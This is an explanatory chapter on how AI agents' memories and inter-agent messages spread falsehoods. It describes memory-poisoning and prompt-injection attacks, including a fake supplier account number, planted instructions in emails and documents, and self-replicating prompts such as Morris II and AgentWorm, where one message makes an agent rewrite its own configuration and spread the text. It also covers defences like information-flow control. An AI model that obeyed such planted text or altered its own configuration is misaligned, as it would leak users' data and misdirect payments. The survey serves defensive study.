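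## AI agents that act on stored notes and on each other's messages

Training can store a falsehood in a model's weights, but an AI agent can also encounter one during its work and save it in a file. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for weeks needs a separate memory. After each session, software saves a summary, a list of facts or a full record of what happened, and before the next session it retrieves whatever seems relevant and adds it to the model's input. A falsehood in this memory can affect decisions long after its source has disappeared.

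### A bank account number in a note

Suppose an agent handles purchasing for a small firm, and a criminal has changed the bank details on the website of the firm's paper supplier.

1. *Reading.* On Monday an employee asks the agent to compare delivery times. The agent opens the paper company's page, which also shows the false account number.
2. *Saving.* At the end of the session, the memory software writes a note: the paper company delivers in three days, and its account number ends in 4471.
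3. *Correction.* On Wednesday the paper company notices the change and restores its page.
4. *Paying.* The following Monday an invoice arrives. The agent retrieves the note and pays 8,000 dollars into the false account.
5. *Saving again.* The memory software records a successful payment to the paper company, with the same account number.

In step 2, the agent's note records the number as a fact about the company, without the address of the web page it came from, the date or any sign that nobody checked it. Restoring the page in step 3 doesn't help, because the agent has no reason to read it again.

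Step 5 closes the loop because next month the agent will find two records with the same number, and the second will look like confirmation. The payment record is almost no evidence that the number is correct, since the bank would have accepted a transfer to any existing account (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The error persists with a gain of 1 because the agent gets no new evidence about the number.

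A genuine invoice with the correct number might not fix the error. A sudden change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud, so an agent that relies on its notes may reject the correct number, much as the car's filter rejected accurate laser readings.

### Wrong facts, hidden instructions and text that copies itself

The account number is wrong, but it isn't a command, so a filter for suspicious commands would miss it. It does harm only when the agent has a reason to use it, and a phone call to the supplier would expose the error.

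An attacker can instead plant an instruction. This is a form of prompt injection, which means text placed in a language model's input that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email containing a false claim that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but if memory software saves the false preference, the agent may leak all later invoices too. Planting false statements or instructions in memory is called *memory poisoning*, and the two can overlap. For example, a false note that the user prefers a certain brand is a statement about the user, but it can steer the agent like an order.

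Some planted text makes a model copy it into its next output, such as an email that another agent will read. The loop gain is the average number of other agents that each infected agent infects. If each agent writes to ten others and 5% of them pass the text on, the gain is 0.5 and the text soon dies out. If 20% pass it on, the gain is 2, and the number of newly infected agents doubles each round until few uninfected ones remain.

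### From a document into memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user without direct access to an agent's memory plants records there just by sending queries. The agent saves its responses and may later retrieve them when another user asks a question. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, report that in the original tests, run under idealized conditions, the attack planted the records in over 95% of cases and succeeded in over 70% on most datasets.

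*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant. The document contains text designed to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The researchers made 700 pairs of false memories and documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, and measured three stages separately.

The first stage was saving the false memories. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, it saved 99.8% of those about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and 91.5% of those meant to change how it used tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5% respectively. The software around the model explains some of this difference, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

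In the next stage, a separate program selected relevant memories in a new conversation. It picked the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. In the last stage, the researchers checked whether a retrieved memory changed the agent's behaviour. In related tasks that involved tools, it led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases.

Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tool-using tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The 99.8% in the paper's summary is only the rate at which one model saved one kind of false memory.

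Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Each product saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers used attacks that had already worked in earlier tests, so the result shows that the products were vulnerable but not how often a new attack would succeed.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries from other agents or from tools did more damage than entries from users. Many other results are harder to interpret because, according to *MemSecBench* (2026), most earlier tests simulated or left out at least one link between planting a false entry, its retrieval and its effect. For example, a test that writes the false entry straight into memory skips the stage where Claude rejected most of the tool-related attacks.

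### How different memories pass a falsehood on

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems on sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added the attacker's text once, to one tool result in the first task, and then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table shows the results for 93 sequences with GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. For the last column, another model first adapted the attacker's text to each memory system by trial and error.

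| Memory system | Text saved | Text retrieved in later tasks | Runs with a later harmful action | The same, with adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora (facts linked to past episodes) | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti (a graph of relations) | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta (memory in several layers) | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

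Graphiti saved the text almost every time, but it retrieves facts about how things are related, and those facts often omitted the text. Mem0 saved the text less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session. Even when the unadapted text was retrieved, it led to a harmful action in at most about a quarter of tasks.

The researchers distinguish *persistence*, in which the agent rereads the original entry, from *propagation*, in which the text also reaches new entries. In the supplier example, the agent's first note persists, and the payment record propagates the false number. Copies played a part in 18% to 40% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved planted text when the text was unadapted, and in 37% to 63% when it was adapted. In those cases, deleting the original entry would not have been enough to clean the memory.

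In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work, harmful actions became rarer over time in four of the systems but stayed at around 15% of tasks in Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the model's input. When the memory already contained about 50 harmless conversations, the rate fell to between 0% and 5% of later tasks, with no harmful actions in Letta. But even a low rate adds up over a whole sequence, and 45% of the Memora runs still included at least one harmful action.

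Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts for this purpose from 31 companies. Many websites had put such links behind buttons that offer an AI summary. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prepared prompt to write the summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and it reports that some attacks on its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked.

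### Morris II and its successors

In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a self-replicating prompt named after an early computer worm. An attacker emails the prompt to someone whose AI assistant retrieves old emails when it drafts new ones. Once the assistant retrieves this email, it leaks private data and copies the prompt into its reply, which carries the prompt to the next assistant. According to Rutgers University course notes from around 2025, nobody had found Morris II in the wild.

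*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes two later demonstrations. Agent Smith placed one manipulated image in the memory of a single simulated agent, and chats between pairs of agents spread its effect to almost all the agents in populations of up to a million. Prompt Infection passed a text from agent to agent within one system.

More recent attacks also survive a restart. *AgentWorm* (2026) attacked a widely used agent framework on a controlled testbed with five language models. A single message made the agent change its own configuration so that the malicious text loaded at every restart. The agent then sent the text to each new agent it encountered. The researchers also examined public configurations of the framework, and none had enabled the controls needed to stop this. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports worms that spread between agent platforms through files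 that the agents load automatically.

These are still demonstrations by researchers. Whether such a text would spread in a real network depends on how many agents read each other's output and how many of the models behind them follow it. Agents can communicate on a large scale. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

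### Errors in a team without an attacker

Teams of agents can also spread ordinary mistakes. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) describes a $500 budget limit that the first two agents in a chain pass on and the third leaves out, so the team overspends. If each agent has a 90% chance of passing on such a limit, the limit gets through five handovers only 59% of the time. False information can also spread, as when one agent wrongly believes that the client has approved a larger budget and the rest of the team accepts this.

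*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single error in the instructions of a team's first agent and tracked how many others adopted it. In a chain, the error advanced one agent at a time. When several agents write to the same colleague, their mentions add up. If each mention has a probability p of convincing the colleague, then after k mentions the probability is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.3, one mention convinces the colleague 30% of the time and three mentions 66% of the time. If all three senders got the claim from the same agent, the colleague has no more evidence than after the first mention. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of the same false confirmation and that agents may store the unverified claim and reuse it later.

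A team of agents can also remove errors. Two papers measure the net effect. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) gives each chain an amplification factor that works like the loop gain. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divides a team's error rate by that of a single agent.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes factors of 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator, apparently from the 2025 study. If these are ratios of a team's error rate to a single agent's, the single agent must have failed in less than 6% of tasks, since no team can fail in more than 100%. The 2025 study also defines a second factor, for the extra computing work that poor coordination creates, so the figures may not refer to wrong answers. The lower factor for coordinated agents still suggests that a coordinator that sees all the agents' work can catch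 some of their mistakes.

### Agents that learn from their own records

A single agent can create a feedback loop by reusing its own past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested this with three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). One answered 2,392 questions about hospital records, another predicted a car's path, and the third identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 solved examples and looked up similar cases before every new task. The table shows how often the agents succeeded, depending on which of their own results went into memory.

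| Results added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct ones | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more closely a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. This helps if the old output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and save it as another example.

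Saving only correct results more than doubled accuracy on hospital records compared with saving nothing. But the researchers selected those results by comparing them with known answers, which an agent in real use doesn't have. Selection by a language model was much less reliable, and in the driving test it led to worse results than adding nothing. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

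Agents may also save general rules drawn from their experience. A household robot, for example, might conclude from a few tasks that mugs are always in the kitchen cupboard. It would then look for mugs only there, so its records would contain only searches of the cupboard, and the next summary of those records would produce the same rule. The patrols that found crime only where they went had the same problem. Deleting the rule would leave the records in place, and the robot could derive the rule from them again.

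Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They ran agents on simulated housework, online shopping and science tasks, with three language models and ten rounds of learning. Agents that stored records of their attempts and the outcomes succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only rules and summaries and 49.3% for agents that stored both. A basic agent that learned nothing between tasks averaged about 41%, so all three kinds of memory helped overall.

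The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records, derived advice from them when a task called for it, and then discarded the advice. The benefit of discarding it varied widely between models. With one model, the agent succeeded at 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the advice and 26.7% when it saved the advice for later. With another, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

These comparisons show that saved advice did harm in these tests, but there is weaker evidence that it did so by reproducing errors. That evidence is only a statistical association between earlier and later rules, and bad advice can still influence the records that remain. *MemForm* (2026) also cites research in which the way an agent turns experience into lasting knowledge created weaknesses without any malicious content.

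### When memory corrects a falsehood

Correct records can protect an agent against planted ones. Sunil and colleagues tested MINJA on an agent that looks up hospital data for staff who share one memory. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with a small Llama model. When the memory already held six records, including two correct answers to other questions about the same patient, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%.

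For GPT-4o-mini, part of the reason was that the search method retrieved records worded similarly to the question. A question that named only the real patient resembled the correct records more closely than it resembled the false ones, which also contained the other patient's number. The Llama agent almost always took in the false instruction but followed the correct examples.

The test covered only one pair of patients, one question and two small models. The second figure for GPT-4o-mini, 6.67%, can't be a share of the 50 attack variants that the researchers describe, so it probably comes from fewer runs. Still, the result fits the comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which planting the text halfway through a sequence generally had less effect than planting it at the start. But such protection requires correct records about the same subject, such as years of correct payments to the paper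 company, and an agent dealing with a new supplier has none.

Whether memory corrects or preserves an error depends largely on what determines the recorded outcome. In the successful experiments, a known answer or a simulated environment determined whether the agent had succeeded, regardless of what the agent believed. In the earlier formula for the loop gain, such an outcome has a c near 0, because it doesn't repeat the agent's error. The record of the payment to the false account has a c of 1, because the transfer goes through whether the account number is right or wrong. If the agent instead recorded whether the paper company had received the money, it would discover the mistake after the first payment, although the firm might already have lost 8,000 dollars.

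## What can break a loop

An agent that records whether its supplier received the money has a check that its own notes can't distort. The security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2025) argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that developers have to build integrity into the architecture of agents and can't make them safe by adding protections to existing designs. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the steps US Air Force Colonel John Boyd used to describe a fighter pilot's decisions. An AI agent repeats the same steps, but outsiders can write much of what it observes.

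### The argument for a new architecture

The argument's premise is that agents must read untrusted sources to be useful. This is hard to dispute for agents that work with the web or email. A purchasing agent barred from opening suppliers' web pages, for example, can't compare their delivery times. An agent confined to a firm's own records is safer, unless those records contain text from outside.

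Schneier and Raghavan add that language models don't reliably separate data from instructions. Both reach the model in one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the sequence marks which tokens have authority. A developer can put markers around a web page to label it as data, but an attacker can write the same markers into the page. They write that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in today's models, a judgement about known methods rather than a proof.

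Agents also save what they read to chat histories, caches and notes. Corrupted state produces corrupted output, which becomes part of later state. A summary of a conversation may include the injected text, and clearing the memory also removes useful context. In the memory experiments, however, one model rejected most of the false memories aimed at its tools, and a few correct records made another attack fail most of the time. Schneier and Raghavan's conclusion that systems with memory can't forget attacks is therefore too strong. The loop gain can be below 1, but an attacker can keep trying.

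Schneier and Raghavan call the result a trilemma, because an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. For example, a fast and intelligent agent has no time to verify its inputs. They contrast such agents with Boyd's pilots, whose radar readings came from the physical world. They mention stealth and jamming as exceptions, and GPS spoofing is another, so a reading isn't trustworthy just because it comes from a physical sensor.

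### Voting among unreliable parts

Schneier and Raghavan also write that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that people rely on shops and hospitals even though the humans who run them make mistakes. The mathematician von Neumann had already worked out when reliable systems can be built from unreliable parts, in his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956).

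In his basic design, three components do the same job, and a fourth passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each of the three errs with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

Three checkers that each err 10% of the time produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. Nine such checkers in three groups, with a second vote among the groups, would be wrong 0.23% of the time. The component that counts the votes can also fail. If it errs 1% of the time, the error rate for three checkers rises from 2.8% to 3.7%. If it errs one time in six or more, repeated voting only moves the error rate towards 50%.

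All this assumes that the checkers err independently. If the three checkers always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as one checker alone. The table shows the cases in between, where the checkers sometimes share one verdict and otherwise err independently.

| Share of cases in which all three checkers share one verdict | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.6% |
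| 50% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 10% |

Feedback makes shared errors more likely. Von Neumann worked out the voting scheme for circuits without loops, though he thought it could also work for circuits with loops, given proper safeguards. He warned that when a signal returns to the component it came from, errors can become correlated and a single mistake can persist. He proposed shuffling the connections so that the signals a component receives stay statistically independent. Three AI agents that read the same memory lack this independence, because one false account number in it can mislead all of them.

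### What a panel of AI judges is worth

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and accept the majority verdict. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often such judges make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel provides about as much information as this number of independent judges:

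n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, acted as judges and picked the better answer in 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Each judge was wrong about 8% of the time. Three independent judges with that error rate would produce a wrong majority in 1.8% of cases, but the actual majority was wrong in 6.7%.

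| Panel | Judges | Worth in independent judges | Average judge correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% |
| Small open models | 5 | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the amount of independent information, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. The majority vote of all eleven was still slightly less accurate than that of the best three, though with 400 pairs a gap of a point or two could be chance. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of independent judges measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

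Other panels show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and that even their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of those errors are debatable, because the test counted as correct whatever most of 100 people had chosen and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models agree on wrong answers more often than less accurate ones do.

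Von Neumann's result shows that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, but it is weak evidence that having similar models check one another will protect an agent.

### Records of origin

Provenance records could show which pieces of evidence share a source. For the purchasing agent, such a record would show that the account number came from a web page on a certain Monday and that nobody had confirmed it. If five pages named the same original report, a reader could count them as one source. Once the firm learns that the web page was false, it can also use these records to find and delete the agent's note and the later payment record that repeated the number.

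*AI Data Security* (2025), joint advice from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping such records in a signed log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Any change to a file changes its hash. Some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can replace the material there. The agencies say that buying enough addresses to poison one large dataset could cost as little as 60 dollars. A developer who compares each downloaded file's hash with the original will notice the replacement.

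A matching hash doesn't show that the file's contents are true, so a falsehood that was already there when the curator computed the hash will pass the check. Content credentials are signed data attached to a picture or other file that record who made it and how it was edited. According to the NSA guidance, they also cannot establish whether the content is true.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognize it later. Watermarks could help developers keep generated text out of training data, or help search tools give it less weight. But a watermark shows only that a machine produced the text, not whether the text is false or which source it came from. A missing watermark proves little, because not every generator adds one and people also write falsehoods. Rewriting might remove a watermark that depends on exact wording, just as rewriting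 by a language model removed most backdoor triggers from training data.

The main drawback is that every system along the way has to preserve the record. If one summarizer drops it, a doubtful claim looks like an established fact, as in the agent's first note about the paper company. Pages collected by web crawlers often have no trusted original to compare them with.

### A measurement outside the loop

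A new measurement that the loop hasn't shaped can show whether a claim is true. Examples are the lane camera in cars, maps from honest neighbours in shared perception, and original data in model training.

Accurate, independent evidence corrects an error slowly if the system averages it in with everything else. Suppose a system moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each observation. Nine out of ten observations repeat its current error, and the tenth is accurate and independent. The error then shrinks by a fifth only once every ten observations. After 30 observations, 51% of the error remains, compared with about 0.1% if every observation were accurate and independent.

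An independent measurement can do more if it is able to stop an action. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that average measures of independence don't show which results one more vote can change. If three models agree on a false account number and a phone call to the supplier counts as a fourth vote, the call is outvoted three to one. The firm should instead hold the payment until the supplier confirms the account number. The employee must also call a phone number the firm already had, because the criminal may have changed the one on the website.

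A comparison can break a loop only if it does not depend on the estimate it tests. The spoofed cars rejected accurate laser readings because their comparison depended on that estimate.

This remedy fails if an attacker also controls the second measurement, or if that measurement checks the wrong thing, as when the bank confirms a transfer but not who received it. For many claims, such as which restaurant is best, no decisive measurement exists. When one does exist, it requires equipment or staff time. If a firm calls to check 200 new or changed account numbers a year, at ten minutes each, the calls take about 33 hours.

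### Slower and smaller updates

A faster loop leaves less time for such checks, which is why Schneier and Raghavan say speed can itself be a weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, and developers use them as training data. Someone who inserts a falsehood shortly before a copy is made may get it copied before editors can remove it. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying the pages in random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them, though freezing helps only if the reviewers recognize the falsehood.

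*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for slower updates, using a model of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity.

1. Each person starts with one independent observation, and all the observations are equally reliable.
2. The AI computes a summary from a weighted average of people's opinions.
3. In each round, people combine the opinions of those they listen to with the AI's summary.
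4. The AI moves its summary part of the way towards the new average of opinions, and the cycle repeats until everyone agrees.

The speed of the AI depends on a number ρ between 0 and 1:

new summary = ρ × old summary + (1 − ρ) × average of current opinions

In the best possible outcome, every original observation has equal weight. Even without AI, the larger of the two groups has too much influence, because people listen mostly to their own group. The paper proves that, for sufficiently segregated groups, there is a threshold for how fast the AI updates. Below this speed, some choices of training weights improve on having no AI across the whole range of segregation and AI use considered in the paper, but above it practically none do.

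An example calculated from the paper's equations shows why. Suppose two thirds of people belong to the majority, and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups. The AI weights the groups by size. Majority members give its summary a weight of 5%, but minority members give it 90%.

| AI system | Final weight of the majority's original observations |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
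| Replaces 90% of its summary each round | 85% |
| Replaces 10% each round | 76% |
| Replaces 1% each round | 68% |
| Best possible outcome | 67% |

The fast AI keeps picking up opinions that the majority has already reinforced and passes them on to the minority. The slow AI mostly keeps its first summary, which it computed before the feedback began. Keeping that summary is similar to keeping original data in a training set.

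Under the theorem, fast updates do not always do harm. If both groups in the example gave the summary a weight of 30%, even the fast AI would reduce the majority's weight to 71%. The model also leaves out the main disadvantage of slow updates, which is that summaries go out of date, because nobody in it learns anything new from outside after the start and the unknown quantity never changes. The paper contains no measurements of real AI systems.

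Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that separate summaries for separate topics improve learning about every topic, and that replacing them with one general summary worsens learning about at least one. This follows partly from their assumptions that each specialized summary uses only opinions about its own topic from the group with first-hand knowledge, and that this group relies on it most.

Limiting only the speed of change does little against an attacker who can wait, as the slow attacks on drones showed. Limiting the total change allowed without confirmation is more useful. Suppose the purchasing agent may send at most 500 dollars in total to a new account until the supplier confirms the money has arrived. The firm then loses 500 dollars instead of 8,000. If the limit applied to each payment separately, 16 payments would cause the full loss.

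Such limits also slow accurate updates. A ten-minute pause would have kept trading programs from acting on the false report of explosions at the White House, but it would also delay their response to a true report. A car can't wait before braking for a pedestrian. Late corrections can also make a loop oscillate.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

Some agent designs let a model read untrusted text but restrict what that text can cause. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL separates planning from data processing, tracks which values depend on which others, and checks the rules before the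 agent uses a tool.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. It would handle the purchasing example like this:

1. *Labelling.* The software marks the employee's request as trusted and the supplier's web page as untrusted.
2. *Hiding.* It stores the page under a variable name. The model that plans the agent's actions sees only this name.
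3. *Extracting.* A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a number of days.
4. *Tracking.* Anything computed partly from untrusted data is normally marked as untrusted too.
5. *Checking.* Before a payment, ordinary software compares the labels with the rules for the payment tool. The account number is untrusted, so the software blocks the payment or asks a person to approve it.

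The final check doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack, because the software examines the labels rather than the wording. This supports Schneier and Raghavan's call for integrity in the architecture, but it weakens their claim that every proposed solution creates new ways to inject instructions.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. When the rules were switched off, practical attacks got past every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules (8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1) because it restricts the agent only when untrusted data reaches the planning model. GPT-4o and o1 are old, so these gains may not hold for current models.

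Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider this comparison unfair because the protected agents had to finish without human approval, while the unprotected ones could take actions that would normally require it. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the security rules into account when planning. Without any approvals, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it reduced the number of approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9.

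PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because it asks the user to approve a document instead of each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once. But this marks the whole email as trusted, so an eleventh task planted by an attacker would also be approved if the user overlooked it. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in tests without attacks and assumed that people would agree to the blocked actions. Frequent requests can also tire people into approving without reading.

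These designs control actions more effectively than facts. If the rule for payments requires a trusted decision to pay but not a trusted account number, the money still goes to the criminal. A false delivery time in the right format can still enter the agent's comparison. The security guarantee also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover a planning model with a backdoor from poisoned training data.

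The labels also have to last beyond one session to protect against a loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes labels for everything an agent writes to memory, retrieves from it or receives from a tool. The supplier's account number would still be labeled untrusted a week later. The payment record would inherit the label, so repetition could not make the number look confirmed. But if the memory software drops the label, the agent may treat the number as trusted in the next session.

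Messages between agents need the same protection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so that the data can't reach the receiving agent as instructions. Another system, SafeFlow, passes risk labels along with tasks and messages, but a model assigns the labels, so they can be wrong.

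### What official guidance asks for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced the joint guidance on May 22, 2025, in a notice titled *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. The agency encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guidance. The recommendations are not legally binding.

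The agencies' most relevant advice for feedback loops is to retest a model whenever new data or user feedback enters it, and to protect that data as carefully as the original training data. They also ask suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no data they know to be compromised. They recommend removing duplicates and near-duplicates from training data because repeated items make models less accurate on new cases. This step could also keep copies of one story from being counted as separate reports.

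Other recommendations assume that websites or models are independent of each other, which may not be true. For data collected from the web, the guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. But one organization can run many sites, as the Pravda network does. The agencies also recommend combining several distinct models, assuming poisoned data will affect only some of them. That may work if the models learned from different data, but the panels of AI judges show that models from different companies can still share most of their mistakes.

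If there are few poisoned examples, the guidance also proposes adding enough clean ones to outnumber them. The later 250-document backdoor study suggests that this may not help, however large the dataset is.

The agencies advise operators to use the speed of a change in the data to judge whether it is an attack. They consider gradual change more likely to be natural and sudden change more likely to be an attack. This may be true of most incidents, but an attacker who knows the rule can make changes gradually, as in the attacks on cars and drones. Operators still need an independent measurement to find the cause of a gradual change.
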